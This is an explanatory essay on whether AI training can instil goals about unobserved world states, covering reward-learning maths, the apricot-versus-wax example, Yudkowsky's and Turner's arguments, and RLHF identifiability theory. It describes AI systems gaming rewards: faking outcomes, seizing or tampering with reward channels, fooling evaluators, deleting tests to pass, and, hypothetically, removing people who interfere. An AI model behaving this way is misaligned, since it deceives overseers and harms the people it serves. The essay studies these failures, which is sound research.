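# Can training give an AI goals about states of the world that its training signal cannot observe?

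## What a training signal measures and what it leaves out

Developers build most current AI systems by training a program that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They let the program act or answer, score the result, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score has to come from something a person or a machine can measure, such as whether code passed its tests, what a camera recorded, or how many stars a user gave a reply. Developers usually want a state of the world that the measurement only indicates, such as code that also works on inputs nobody tested. It is an open question what a system trained on the measurement ends up pursuing, and whether that can ever be the state of the world itself.

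A small example shows most of the difficulty. It comes from *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A developer wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. A camera points at the room, and a person presses a button whenever they see an apricot on the plate. Suppose the person, like the agent, sees the plate only through the camera.

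This is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, defines the main terms. An agent acts on an environment and receives observations, here the camera's pictures. Its policy is the rule that turns the observations so far into a probability for each possible action. Reward is a number that arrives along the way, here 1 when the person presses and 0 otherwise. An episode is one stretch of behaviour, say five minutes with a fruit bowl, after which the room is reset. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, usually discounted for delay. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent earns slightly more for the quicker apricot.

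The pictures depend on the state of the room, including what the fruit is made of, but many states can produce the same picture. A latent state is a fact about the room that the reward does not measure directly. Whether the fruit is a real apricot is a latent state, because the person presses when they see what looks like an apricot, and a good wax copy looks the same.

Other kinds of training lower a loss, which measures error, instead of raising a reward. A language model learning to predict text has a high loss when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. Reward and loss are both training signals, numbers computed from measurements and used to update the parameters. The grader is the person or program that turns observations into that number. In the apricot example the grader is a person, but often it is another program. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains a two-armed robot on tasks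 such as packing a phone, uses small image classifiers as graders. Each classifier receives only the current pictures from one head camera and two wrist cameras, not the robot's actions or earlier pictures, and returns a single bit for success or no success. Once it has reported a success, the reward stays on.

### How a reward changes a policy

Write θ for the parameters and J(θ) for the average return that the policy earns with them. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Working it out might seem to require a theory of fruit, plates and people with buttons, but it does not. The probability of a whole episode is a product of two sorts of factor: the policy's probabilities for the actions, and the world's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's terms do not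 contain θ, so they vanish when one differentiates. What remains, leaving the discount aside, is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to time t, aₜ is the action the agent then took, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave to that action, Gₜ is the return from that moment on, and E is an average over episodes. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then sets

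θ ← θ + η · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where η is a small step size. In words: take the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, and move along it in proportion to the reward that followed. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) makes the same observation about the missing physics: because the agent samples its actions at random, nobody has to differentiate through an environment whose workings they do not know.

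Suppose the agent reaches for the apricot with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing, and that a single parameter sets this probability through the S-shaped logistic curve. If it reaches and the person presses, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the parameter rises by 0.4, and the probability of reaching rises from 20% to about 27%. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 14%. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise explains that, under this formula, a return of +1 makes the executed action more likely in that state and a return of −1 makes it less likely.

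Suppose somebody swaps the fruit in the bowl overnight for wax apricots that look and handle the same. The camera delivers the same pictures, the agent makes the same movements, and the person sees the same thing and presses at the same moment. The update formula has no term for the apricot itself, and every quantity in it is the same as the day before, so the parameter again rises by 0.4. Two histories with the same observations and actions, for both the agent and the grader, produce the same update even if the state of the world differed. This is also true of training on a loss, because a loss is computed from what somebody recorded.

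A slightly different case is more common in practice. Suppose the agent can tell a real bowl from a wax one, but the person cannot. The agent picks the real bowl with probability p, and the person gives the same reward either way. The updates are no longer identical, because each favours the bowl the agent picked, but they cancel on average: p · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · p = 0. The reward therefore favours neither bowl, and any drift comes from chance or side effects of whatever else the agent is learning.

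Language models that learn from automatic checks are in this position. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a verifier (a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests) that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Training raises the total share of accepted responses, which counts correct and wrong ones alike. They also proved that the complete training record, including every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong. Collecting more of the same data therefore cannot distinguish these two cases. The formal theory of identifiability (whether data single out one goal among several) generalizes this point.

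### Hidden from the agent, hidden from the signal

The hidden states discussed in reinforcement learning textbooks are nearly always states hidden from the agent, which is a different problem from the one in the apricot example. A robot in a maze, for instance, sees the corridor in front of it but not its position on the map. In the standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets only observations of the state, but the reward depends on the true state. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025), a conference paper from 2000 that has since reappeared online, gave an early algorithm for this setting. The algorithm uses only the observations, the actions and the sequence of rewards, and needs no knowledge of the underlying state. But each state in the paper's model has its own reward, so the true state still shapes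 what the agent learns. If the person with the button could infallibly detect real apricots, an agent with a blurred camera would still receive reward only for real apricots.

Simulators make it easy to base reward on information the agent isn't given. A program that simulates a kitchen stores the position of every object, so a developer can reward the agent according to those positions while showing it only rendered images.

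When a state is hidden from the training signal, the reward cannot depend on it. If nothing that reaches the grader depends on whether the apricot is wax, a real apricot earns no more than a wax one, even if the agent can feel the difference through a pressure sensor in its gripper. Giving the missing fact to another part of the training system does not help. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that use a second network, the critic, to predict returns during training, and gives the critic information that the policy never receives. The paper proves that the policy gradient stays the same whatever the extra information is. That information can make learning less noisy, but it does not change what earns reward.

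Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *CriticHack* by fine-tuning a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In one set of runs, the reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores eight camera frames against the instruction. In the other, it came from the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. Both sets used the same starting policy, task and training algorithm.

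| Reward computed from | Change in middle drawer opened | Change in wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator state | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point change is within the margin of error. The difference between policies trained on camera frames and those trained on simulator state also appeared on a physical robot arm. Policies trained on camera frames opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on simulator state and 8.3% for the untrained starting policy.

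This case differs from the apricot because the camera did record the relevant fact. A frame with the upper drawer open shows which drawer it is, but that information was lost in the scoring. Given one success and one wrong-drawer failure by the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 85% for failures of all kinds. It makes no difference to the update where the fact is lost, only whether the final score depends on it.

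OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's comparisons of video clips. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Any better check similarly adds something to what the training signal measures. If a person walks into the room and bites the apricot, for example, the signal can include its taste. But some facts always remain unmeasured, and the question is whether training can give an AI goals about them.

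### Three goals that fit the same training

The updates change the agent's parameters, which may come to implement any policy that would have earned the reward. A goal here means whatever outcome a system's choices reliably steer towards, in new situations as well as old ones. After many successful episodes with real apricots, the agent might have a goal about the signal, such as getting the person to press the button. It might have a goal about another proxy, meaning anything that went together with apricots during training, such as a round orange thing on the plate. Or it might have the goal about the world that the developer intended, which is for an apricot to be on the plate whether or not anyone is looking.

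| Situation | Button pressed | Round orange thing on plate | Apricot on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe apricot on the plate, person watching | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty plate, person watching | no | no | no |
| Wax apricot on the plate, person fooled | yes | yes | no |
| Empty plate, agent presses the button | yes | no | no |
| Green apricot on the plate, person recognises it | yes | no | yes |
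| Ripe apricot on the plate, camera unplugged | no | yes | yes |

If training contains only the situations in the top two rows, the three goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. The other rows are cases that distinguish between the goals, and an agent meets them when it gains new options.

Arbital turns this into a toy model. Some variables describe the room, and one of them, E₁, represents the apricot. The agent receives a picture S, which depends on the room in a complicated way, and a reward R. At first the developer limits the agent to a narrow range of actions, within which R equals E₁. Later the range widens, and the agent can reach states where R is 1 and E₁ is 0 more easily than it can fetch apricots. Arbital lists four ways to do this: making fake apricots that fool the person, seizing the button, altering the link between the button and what reaches the agent, and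 taking over the reward channel. A goal about the signal can also take several forms. An agent that aims at the person's belief could use the fakes but would have no reason to seize the button, while one that aims at the reward number will take whichever route is easiest.

Arbital's entry predicts that an agent trained with current methods would learn to fetch apricots early on and move to the easier routes later, though it reports no test. This prediction conflates two cases. If training continues after the range widens, the updates will reinforce wax apricots whatever the agent's goal was before. If training has stopped, the agent's behavior depends on the goal it already has. The entry also warns that if some feature of the picture always matches the apricot, an agent that passes the experiment may only be pursuing that feature.

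Goodhart's law, which *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* applies to reward, is the economist Charles Goodhart's claim that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the example, the regularity is that button presses coincide with apricots on the plate, and the pressure comes from an agent searching for ways to get the button pressed.

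When people want something, they ordinarily have in mind a goal about the world. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of wanting a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily. Someone can want this without ever finding out whether it is true, and being tricked into believing it would not satisfy the wish. But the essay adds that people's wants refer to things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things, unlike an apricot, may correspond to nothing outside that picture, such as the happiness of ghosts.

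*Reward button alignment* asks whether a capable agent trained with such a button would want the button pressed or some odd thing that training happened to instil. The remaining possibility is that it would want the apricot. Researchers disagree about whether training can produce that goal when no reward ever depended on the difference between an apricot and a perfect imitation. They also disagree about what besides the reward might determine the agent's goal, such as its prior knowledge or the order in which it learns things.

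## Arguments over whether unobserved states can be made a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument that current methods cannot reliably produce the apricot goal. He developed it in Arbital's entry on environmental goals and stated it more bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list of reasons to expect that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks the argument rests on a mistaken view of what reward does.

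### From sensor readings to disaster

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that there is no known way to use the sensory inputs, rewards and losses available to developers to make anything inside a system point at a particular object or event in the environment. In theory, he says, current methods work at most for goals that are fairly simple functions of the inputs, such as "the picture shows an apricot" or "the reward is 1".

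Yudkowsky adds that, whatever a sensor shows, some possible world would produce that reading and still be a disaster for people. For example, a webcam can show a tidy room with an apricot on a plate while anything happens outside the frame. He stresses that this is a fact about environments, so a better learning algorithm would not change it.

The last premise is that an agent caring only about the reading will use fakes or seize the button once that becomes easier, because it has no preference among the ways of producing the reading. A capable enough agent could also secure the reading permanently by getting rid of anyone who might interfere. Yudkowsky concludes that such a goal would be lethal in a sufficiently capable agent even if training had instilled it perfectly.

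The premise about the world is hard to deny, but it is weak. It establishes only that some disastrous state of the world would give the right reading, not how hard that state would be to bring about. Each extra sensor makes the reading harder to fake. The danger therefore depends on how far growing capability makes faking the reading easier than fetching fruit, and on how long the goal lasts. An agent that wants a reward of 1 for the next five minutes, for example, has little use for permanent control of the reward button.

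The premise about methods has some support in the formal theory of reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews a theorem that Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 for agents that receive only a stream of observations. Anything such an agent wants must show up in how it steers its observations. Under that assumption, a reward function can represent a preference among policies exactly when the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about discounting over time. In a framework like this, two rooms that produce the same observations have the same value, so nobody could write down a preference for real apricots over perfect copies.

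But that limit comes from the notation. Abel and Ho treat reward as one goal language among several. In classical planning, an older branch of AI, a goal is a condition on states of affairs, such as "an apricot is on the plate". Such a goal is easy to write down, but getting a training process to produce a system that acts on it is hard.

Yudkowsky grants that a trained system's goals might come to be about its environment by accident, as people's partly are, and thinks that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might contain a simple method. But he says nobody today can do it on purpose. He also argues against relying on accident. Training corrects a false belief because the system's predictions fail, but nothing corrects a goal that fits the training signal in every training case and diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. An agent could therefore learn exactly how apricots differ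 from wax and still have a goal that ignores the difference.

### A test with a widening range of action

Arbital proposes an experiment based on its toy model, in which a variable E₁ stands for the apricot and R for the reward. The experimenters repeatedly widen the agent's range of actions, each time giving it a new and easier way to obtain R without producing E₁. In the first phase, an extra signal tells the agent whenever it has obtained R in this way. In the second phase, the experimenters switch that signal off and keep widening the range. They hope that the agent has by then learned something general, such as to leave the reward channel alone or to pursue what R originally indicated. They can check this in a simulation, because they can read E₁ directly without passing it to the training process.

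Yudkowsky sets two conditions to rule out trivial solutions. The agent has to get better at producing apricots as its range grows, so switching off its learning doesn't count. It also has to be able to interfere with every channel eventually, including the extra signal, because a capable agent in the real world could put a screen in front of any camera.

Yudkowsky thinks even a pass might not show much, because the agent may have learned only to avoid interference that it causes itself. Suppose a stranger wedges the reward button down. An agent that wants apricots on the plate will keep fetching them, but one that wants reward without tampering will have no reason to, because it is already getting reward and has not tampered. Yudkowsky would expect a method that identified the cause of the reward to do better here than one that trained against tampering. He still thinks the experiment is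 worth running, because an agent might learn to avoid tampering by identifying the cause of the reward.

The stranger would be a good addition to the test, as would fakes that the extra signal could not have caught. That signal is also a measurement, so an agent could finish the first phase with the goal of avoiding whatever triggered it.

### Whose apricot?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the developer can at least say which state of the world the agent should pursue. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is itself unsolved. He models a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal network of variables X, who picks the action a that maximizes

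E[ u(X) | do(a) ]

where u is the person's utility function and do(a) means that the person brings a about. Most of the variables are latent: the person infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches the eye, and has to choose on the basis of estimates.

The person also never has to work out u in full. To choose between two actions, they only need to know how u changes with the variables that the actions affect. This is how somebody can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about. An AI can't learn of this value by watching the person, because none of the person's choices depend on it.

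Wentworth describes what could happen if an AI tried to learn people's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a country that few people follow. If the pictures show mass graves, people rank the world low. If they don't, nobody notices the genocide, and the AI may conclude that people mind mass killings only when the news covers them. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the consequences and had the concepts to understand the actions, as a premodern thinker might not have had for genetic engineering.

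The pointers problem itself is to say which things in the world, or in another system's world model, correspond to the variables in a person's head. Depression may be an example. Many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as a single hidden condition. An AI might model each problem accurately without having a variable for depression. It would then be unclear what the AI should change if someone asked it to cure depression, and changing the person's belief that they are depressed would be a bad answer. Wentworth sees a dilemma here, because an AI that adopts the human model inherits its mistakes, while a better model may not contain the things people care about.

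He thinks the problem is worse for some concepts than for others. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tells you about others, so even an alien would probably have a concept for them. Apricots should be easy too. Some evidence also suggests that developers can bring a model's concepts closer to people's. Google DeepMind (2025) generated millions of human-like judgments about which of several images is the odd one out, and fine-tuned vision models on them. The models' internal representations, which had been jumbled, came to separate broad categories such as animals and food. This makes it more plausible that models and people could share concepts for things people can recognise in pictures. It is weaker evidence for variables such as happiness, and because it concerns how a system sorts images, it doesn't show what the system would pursue.

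### Turner's reply

Turner objects that trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. In the update rule, reward is only a scaling factor. It strengthens whatever computation led to the action but does not make the agent think about reward.

In Turner's example, a person trains an agent to put trash in a bin, pressing a button each time it does. If the agent acts by recognising trash and moving it to the bin, the presses strengthen those computations. They strengthen a computation like "do what gets the button pressed" only if the agent was already running it. If an agent that already cares about putting trash away later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves trash lying around. Turner admits that an agent that hit the button by chance early on could learn to keep pressing it, and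 he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences.

On this view, a reward function does not state a goal, and asking whether it captures what the developer wants is often the wrong question. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer gives the treat for its effect on the dog, even though the trainer doesn't want a dog that merely lifts its paws. Abel and Ho agree that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, but they think rewards express preferences among policies, which is closer to the view that Turner rejects.

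Yudkowsky asks how anyone could get an agent to care about apricots when it has only ever received sensor readings. Turner replies by asking why we should expect it to care about the sensor readings either. If the agent always works in a room with blue walls, the goal of keeping the walls blue fits its training as well as the goal of earning reward, yet nobody expects it to care about the walls. He also notes that people come to care about dogs and friends, although their brains learn partly from reward.

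This refutes one step in the original argument. Arbital's entry describes an agent that somebody has defined or trained to want a certain percept. But if the training signal is the same for an apricot and a wax copy, and a goal about apricots produces the same behaviour as a goal about their shared appearance, then training updates can't favour the goal about appearance. So the fact that training runs on observations is no reason to expect a goal about observations by default. Someone who expects that goal needs another argument, such as that it leads to more reward wherever the signal is wrong.

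Yudkowsky's practical conclusion still holds under Turner's argument, which makes the problem harder in one respect. If reward does not specify a goal, a developer can't use it to specify the apricot goal, and can't rely on it to produce the button goal either. Turner accepts that nobody knows a reliable way to give very capable agents the values people want them to have. He advises choosing rewards and training data for the thoughts they will strengthen. To do that, a developer would need to know which thoughts lie behind the agent's behaviour, and different thoughts can produce the same behaviour.

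He argues that a good goal, once present, would last. An agent that comes to care about bananas early in training has a reason to steer its later training so that it keeps producing bananas. This seems right for an agent that understands its own training, but it would apply just as well to an agent that cares about fruit in general and has only ever seen bananas. At most, the argument makes what happens early in training more important.

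Turner wrote this reply in 2022 about policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, reports that the writer Gwern disputes it for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the dispute. Part of the disagreement is about words, since a training algorithm can increase reward while the policy it produces aims at something else. But some systems choose each action by searching for the one with the highest predicted reward, and if the search involves no approximation, this difference disappears. Turner concedes the point for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, but doubts that real systems approach it.

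In a larger concession, he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he once did, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it a model's main goal. One reason is that his 2022 argument assumed agents know nothing about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Language models have by then read a great deal about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have.

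The dispute resumed in 2026 over current models. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* went through Yudkowsky's list point by point and at first cited a preference that Anthropic's model Claude had expressed in conversation as evidence against the premise about methods. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether that preference is about the world or about Claude's own inputs, and that no public technique gives good reason to expect one rather than the other. The essay's author agreed to remove the passage but still found the objection as unsatisfying as the complaint that language models "just" predict the next word.

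Another commenter in the same thread thought there was evidence of progress, because current models delete all the tests to get a passing result less often than earlier models did. He argued that if developers had only been swapping one preference about inputs for another, there would have to be some general bias towards such preferences, and he saw no reason to believe in one. However, the drop in deleted tests doesn't decide this. A grader can easily observe whether the tests are still there, so a model that cares only about what graders check would also stop deleting them. Better evidence would be a model that, without any prompting, fixes a fault no grader looks for.

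### What an inner state is about

If the reward does not settle what a goal is about, we need some other way to determine it. Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem using the frog. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view. These are usually flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. If the frog's visual state means "fly" or "food", the frog is mistaken about the pellet, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right. Ruth Millikan favoured food, because snapping was useful to the frog's ancestors when it caught food. Karen Neander favoured the small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system can pick out.

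Fred Dretske held that an internal state can come to represent a feature of the environment through learning. According to *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022), his account requires that the state correlate with the feature, and that the system learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty will learn to eat them whenever its visual system enters a certain state. For Dretske, that state now represents red pellets, and the bird eats because it "thinks" there are red pellets in front of it.

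The bird's state also correlates with patches of red light on its retina, so the words "partly because" matter a good deal. The bird would not have learned to eat the pellets if they had been painted stones, so its learning depended on the pellets themselves, through their taste. Similarly, a frog's ancestors could not have lived on specks that weren't food. In the apricot example, however, the agent would have learned exactly the same thing from wax fruit. Applied strictly, Dretske's condition therefore suggests that the agent's state represents things that look like apricots, unless some signal in its history depended on the real fruit. This is close to Yudkowsky's premise about methods, but it is a claim about meaning and does not predict what the agent will do when it can tell real apricots from lookalikes.

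*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers what kind of purpose should fix the meaning of an AI's states. If it is the designers' intention, then an agent that serves wax has a state about apricots and has made a mistake. If it is whatever counts as survival for an AI, a state might instead be about the things that keep the system in use. The book favors the kind of purpose that would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge, but concludes that it is far from obvious which kind that is.

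Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too weak for goals, since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them. It develops internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. Yet it pursues nothing, and its answers have no effect on which picture comes next. Reinforcement learning is different because an action can be valuable for what it makes possible later. In Q-learning, a method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, the estimate moves in the direction of

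R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that walking to the fruit bowl earns nothing in itself and has an estimated value of 0, but that picking up an apricot from there has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the expression comes to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for walking to the bowl goes up. The agent learns to walk there because of what follows, and Butlin argues that this kind of history is what gives a system goals. What the formula passes back is reward, though, so his account explains why the agent has a goal without settling whether the goal is about the reward or the apricot.

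According to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. Unlike a frog that just responds to specks, such a system might have separate variables in its model for the fruit, the picture and the button. Which of these it uses to rank its plans is a question about its mechanism, and the answer has consequences for its behaviour.

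### What experiments could settle

Millikan and Neander could agree about every snap the frog will ever make, so no experiment will decide between them. No experiment is needed to show that a sensor could give a good reading while the world is in a disastrous state. Most of the remaining disputes are empirical. Whether an agent that has learned to fetch apricots switches to wax ones when it gets the chance depends on the agent and its training. Researchers can investigate, one concept at a time, whether AI systems have counterparts to people's concepts.

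Turner has said he would be proved wrong about reward by a published system that, when it must choose between getting more reward and completing the task, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach reward maximization. The system would also have to act on the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. If no such system ever appears, that will count against goals about the signal, but an agent that wants round orange things on plates would not meet these conditions either.

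A working method would also refute the claim that no known method lets developers choose an agent's goal. Its inventors would need to pick the goal in advance, train an agent without any signal that distinguishes the goal from its proxies, and then show that the agent pursues the goal in situations where the proxies require different actions. In a simulator, they could repeat this many times with different goals to rule out luck.

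## Theory: what feedback can and cannot tell apart

For training to produce one goal rather than another, something has to favour that goal, most obviously the feedback. How far feedback can favour one goal over another is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a person gives unlimited feedback based on a goal. The goal is identifiable if no other goal would have produced the same feedback. Theorists usually represent the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world, and ask how much of that function a perfect learner could recover from the feedback.

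*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each kind of feedback as a function from reward functions to data. If two reward functions lead to the same data, no learner can tell them apart, however much data it collects. This is harmless when the same behaviour is best under both, so the learner does not always need to identify the reward function exactly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the reward functions that fit the data, and defines it for several kinds of feedback, including a person's preference between the behaviour of two other agents.

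### When the evaluator sees everything

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of episodes, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well with the reward model. The standard theory assumes that the person sees every state in both episodes and usually, but not always, picks the better one:

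P(s preferred to s′) = σ( β · [G(s) − G(s′)] )

Here s and s′ are trajectories, the complete sequences of states in the two episodes. G(s) is the return of trajectory s, σ is the logistic curve, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better trajectory.

Suppose β is 1, and over many repeats the person prefers an episode with an apricot on the plate to one with an empty plate 88% of the time. The logistic curve equals 0.88 only at about 2, so the apricot episode's return must be about 2 higher. Doing this for every pair gives every difference in return. Skalse and colleagues proved that ideal comparisons of this kind determine the return of each possible trajectory, up to a constant added to all returns. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy has the highest average return, so the comparisons also determine the best policy.

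They do not determine the reward at each step, but this ambiguity is harmless. For example, a reward function could add 5 for picking up the apricot and subtract 5 for putting it down. With no discounting, every episode that ends with empty hands would have the same return as before.

The person's mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how close two options are in value. Someone who always picked the better episode would reveal only an order, such as real apricot, then wax apricot, then empty plate. That order wouldn't tell the agent whether to serve wax for certain or take an even chance between a real apricot and an empty plate. Inferring values from mistakes works only if the mistakes follow the logistic formula and the data is unlimited. Skalse and colleagues list both requirements as limitations.

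### When the evaluator sees only part

In practice, evaluators miss a lot. A chatbot may read web pages that its users never open, and a coding agent may produce logs thousands of lines long. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that observes the full state while the evaluator receives only an observation o. After seeing o, the evaluator gives each trajectory s a probability B(s | o). The matrix **B** holds these probabilities, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying **B** by the returns gives (**B**·G)(o), the return that the evaluator expects after seeing o. The evaluator then compares episodes by the formula above, using expected returns in place of true ones.

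Standard RLHF takes no account of what the evaluator missed. It credits the evaluator's estimate to the trajectory that actually happened, and so learns

G_obs(s) = (**B**·G)(O(s))

where O(s) is what the evaluator sees when s happens. Averaging G_obs over the episodes that a policy π produces gives J_obs(π), which is how good the policy looks. Averaging the true return gives J(π), which is how good it is. With unlimited data, and provided each state always looks the same to the evaluator, RLHF selects a policy with the highest J_obs.

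The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. On trajectories that look better than they are, the overestimation error is G_obs − G, and it is zero on all others. The underestimation error is G − G_obs on trajectories that look worse than they are, and zero on all others. Write E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of failure, measured against a reference policy, which here is the one that is truly best:

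- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ than the reference policy and also looks better (higher J_obs).
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ than the reference policy but is actually worse (lower J).

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor learns more about the student's work, but the meeting time could have been put to better use.

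The main theorem is that if the policy RLHF selects is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

because the two errors together make up the whole gap between appearance and reality. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls this gap the evaluation error. The selected policy looks better than the reference policy and is worse, so its gap is larger. The gap can only be larger if E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower.

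The definition of deceptive inflation does not require the agent to intend to deceive, or even to represent the evaluator. The theorem is about which policy scores highest, and a policy of serving wax could score highest whatever the agent's goal.

The evaluator cannot always avoid the problem by judging differently, as one of the paper's counterexamples shows when adapted to the apricot. Suppose a wax apricot always reaches the plate, but a real one occasionally rolls off and leaves the plate empty. The evaluator cannot tell wax from real, so RLHF learns one value for a plate with fruit and another for an empty plate. If fruit gets the higher value, the best policy is to serve wax, which never rolls off, and if the empty plate does, the best policy is to serve nothing. No pattern of choices by the evaluator makes real apricots the best option. When both kinds of fruit were equally easy to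 serve, they earned the same reward, but a slight difference in reliability is enough for wax to earn more on average whenever fruit has the higher value.

The one exception, which is unrealistic, is an evaluator that knows exactly which policy the agent follows and how the world works, and reasons perfectly from both. For such an evaluator, J_obs equals J. It would know that this agent serves wax and would mark it down without inspecting the fruit.

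### Values that no feedback can separate

Part of the problem comes from ignoring what the evaluator missed. An obvious remedy is to tell the learner about it, so Lang and colleagues asked what a learner could recover if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

Take the simplest case. An episode ends with either a real or a wax apricot on the plate. The two look identical, and the person thinks each equally likely. Their feedback then depends only on the average of the two values, so all of these fit it equally well:

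| Value of a real apricot | Value of a wax apricot | Value of what the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | −9 | 1 |

The top row describes someone who cares only about appearances, the second someone who cares only about real apricots, and the third someone who prefers wax. Even a million comparisons of fruit with an empty plate would not help the learner choose among the three.

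The general theorem is that a return function G̃ produces the same feedback as the true one, G, exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker **B** ∩ im Γ

The constant c is the harmless one from before. The kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero in each row of the evaluator's table. In the example, one such change adds 10 to the real apricot and subtracts 10 from the wax one, turning values of 1 and 1 into 11 and −9. Γ adds up the rewards of a trajectory's states, with any discount, to give its return. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function could produce. The symbol ∩ means that G′ must belong to both sets. Lang and colleagues call this overlap the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, feedback determines the return function up to a constant, as it does for an evaluator who sees everything.

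The requirement about Γ can make a hidden state identifiable. One of the paper's examples depends on how long such states last, and the following version uses fruit. Suppose real and wax apricots reach the plate equally often, and the agent earns some value for each minute that an apricot stays there. Each minute, somebody takes away a real apricot with probability 80% and a wax one with probability 20%. The person giving feedback knows this but can't tell real apricots from wax ones.

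If a fruit disappears after one minute, it was real with probability 80%. If it disappears after two, it is equally likely to have been real or wax, because 0.2 × 0.8 is the same as 0.8 × 0.2. Let x be the value per minute of a real apricot and y that of a wax one, both relative to an empty plate and without discounting. The feedback on one-minute fruits gives 0.8x + 0.2y, and the feedback on two-minute fruits gives x + y. If these come to 0.8 and 1, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. The learner has learned that the person cares only about real apricots, even though the person never identified one.

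In this case feedback does carry information about more than appearances, but only if the learner knows the person's beliefs and those beliefs respond to some trace that the hidden fact leaves. If a wax apricot disappeared at the same rate as a real one, there would be no such trace, and the ambiguity would return.

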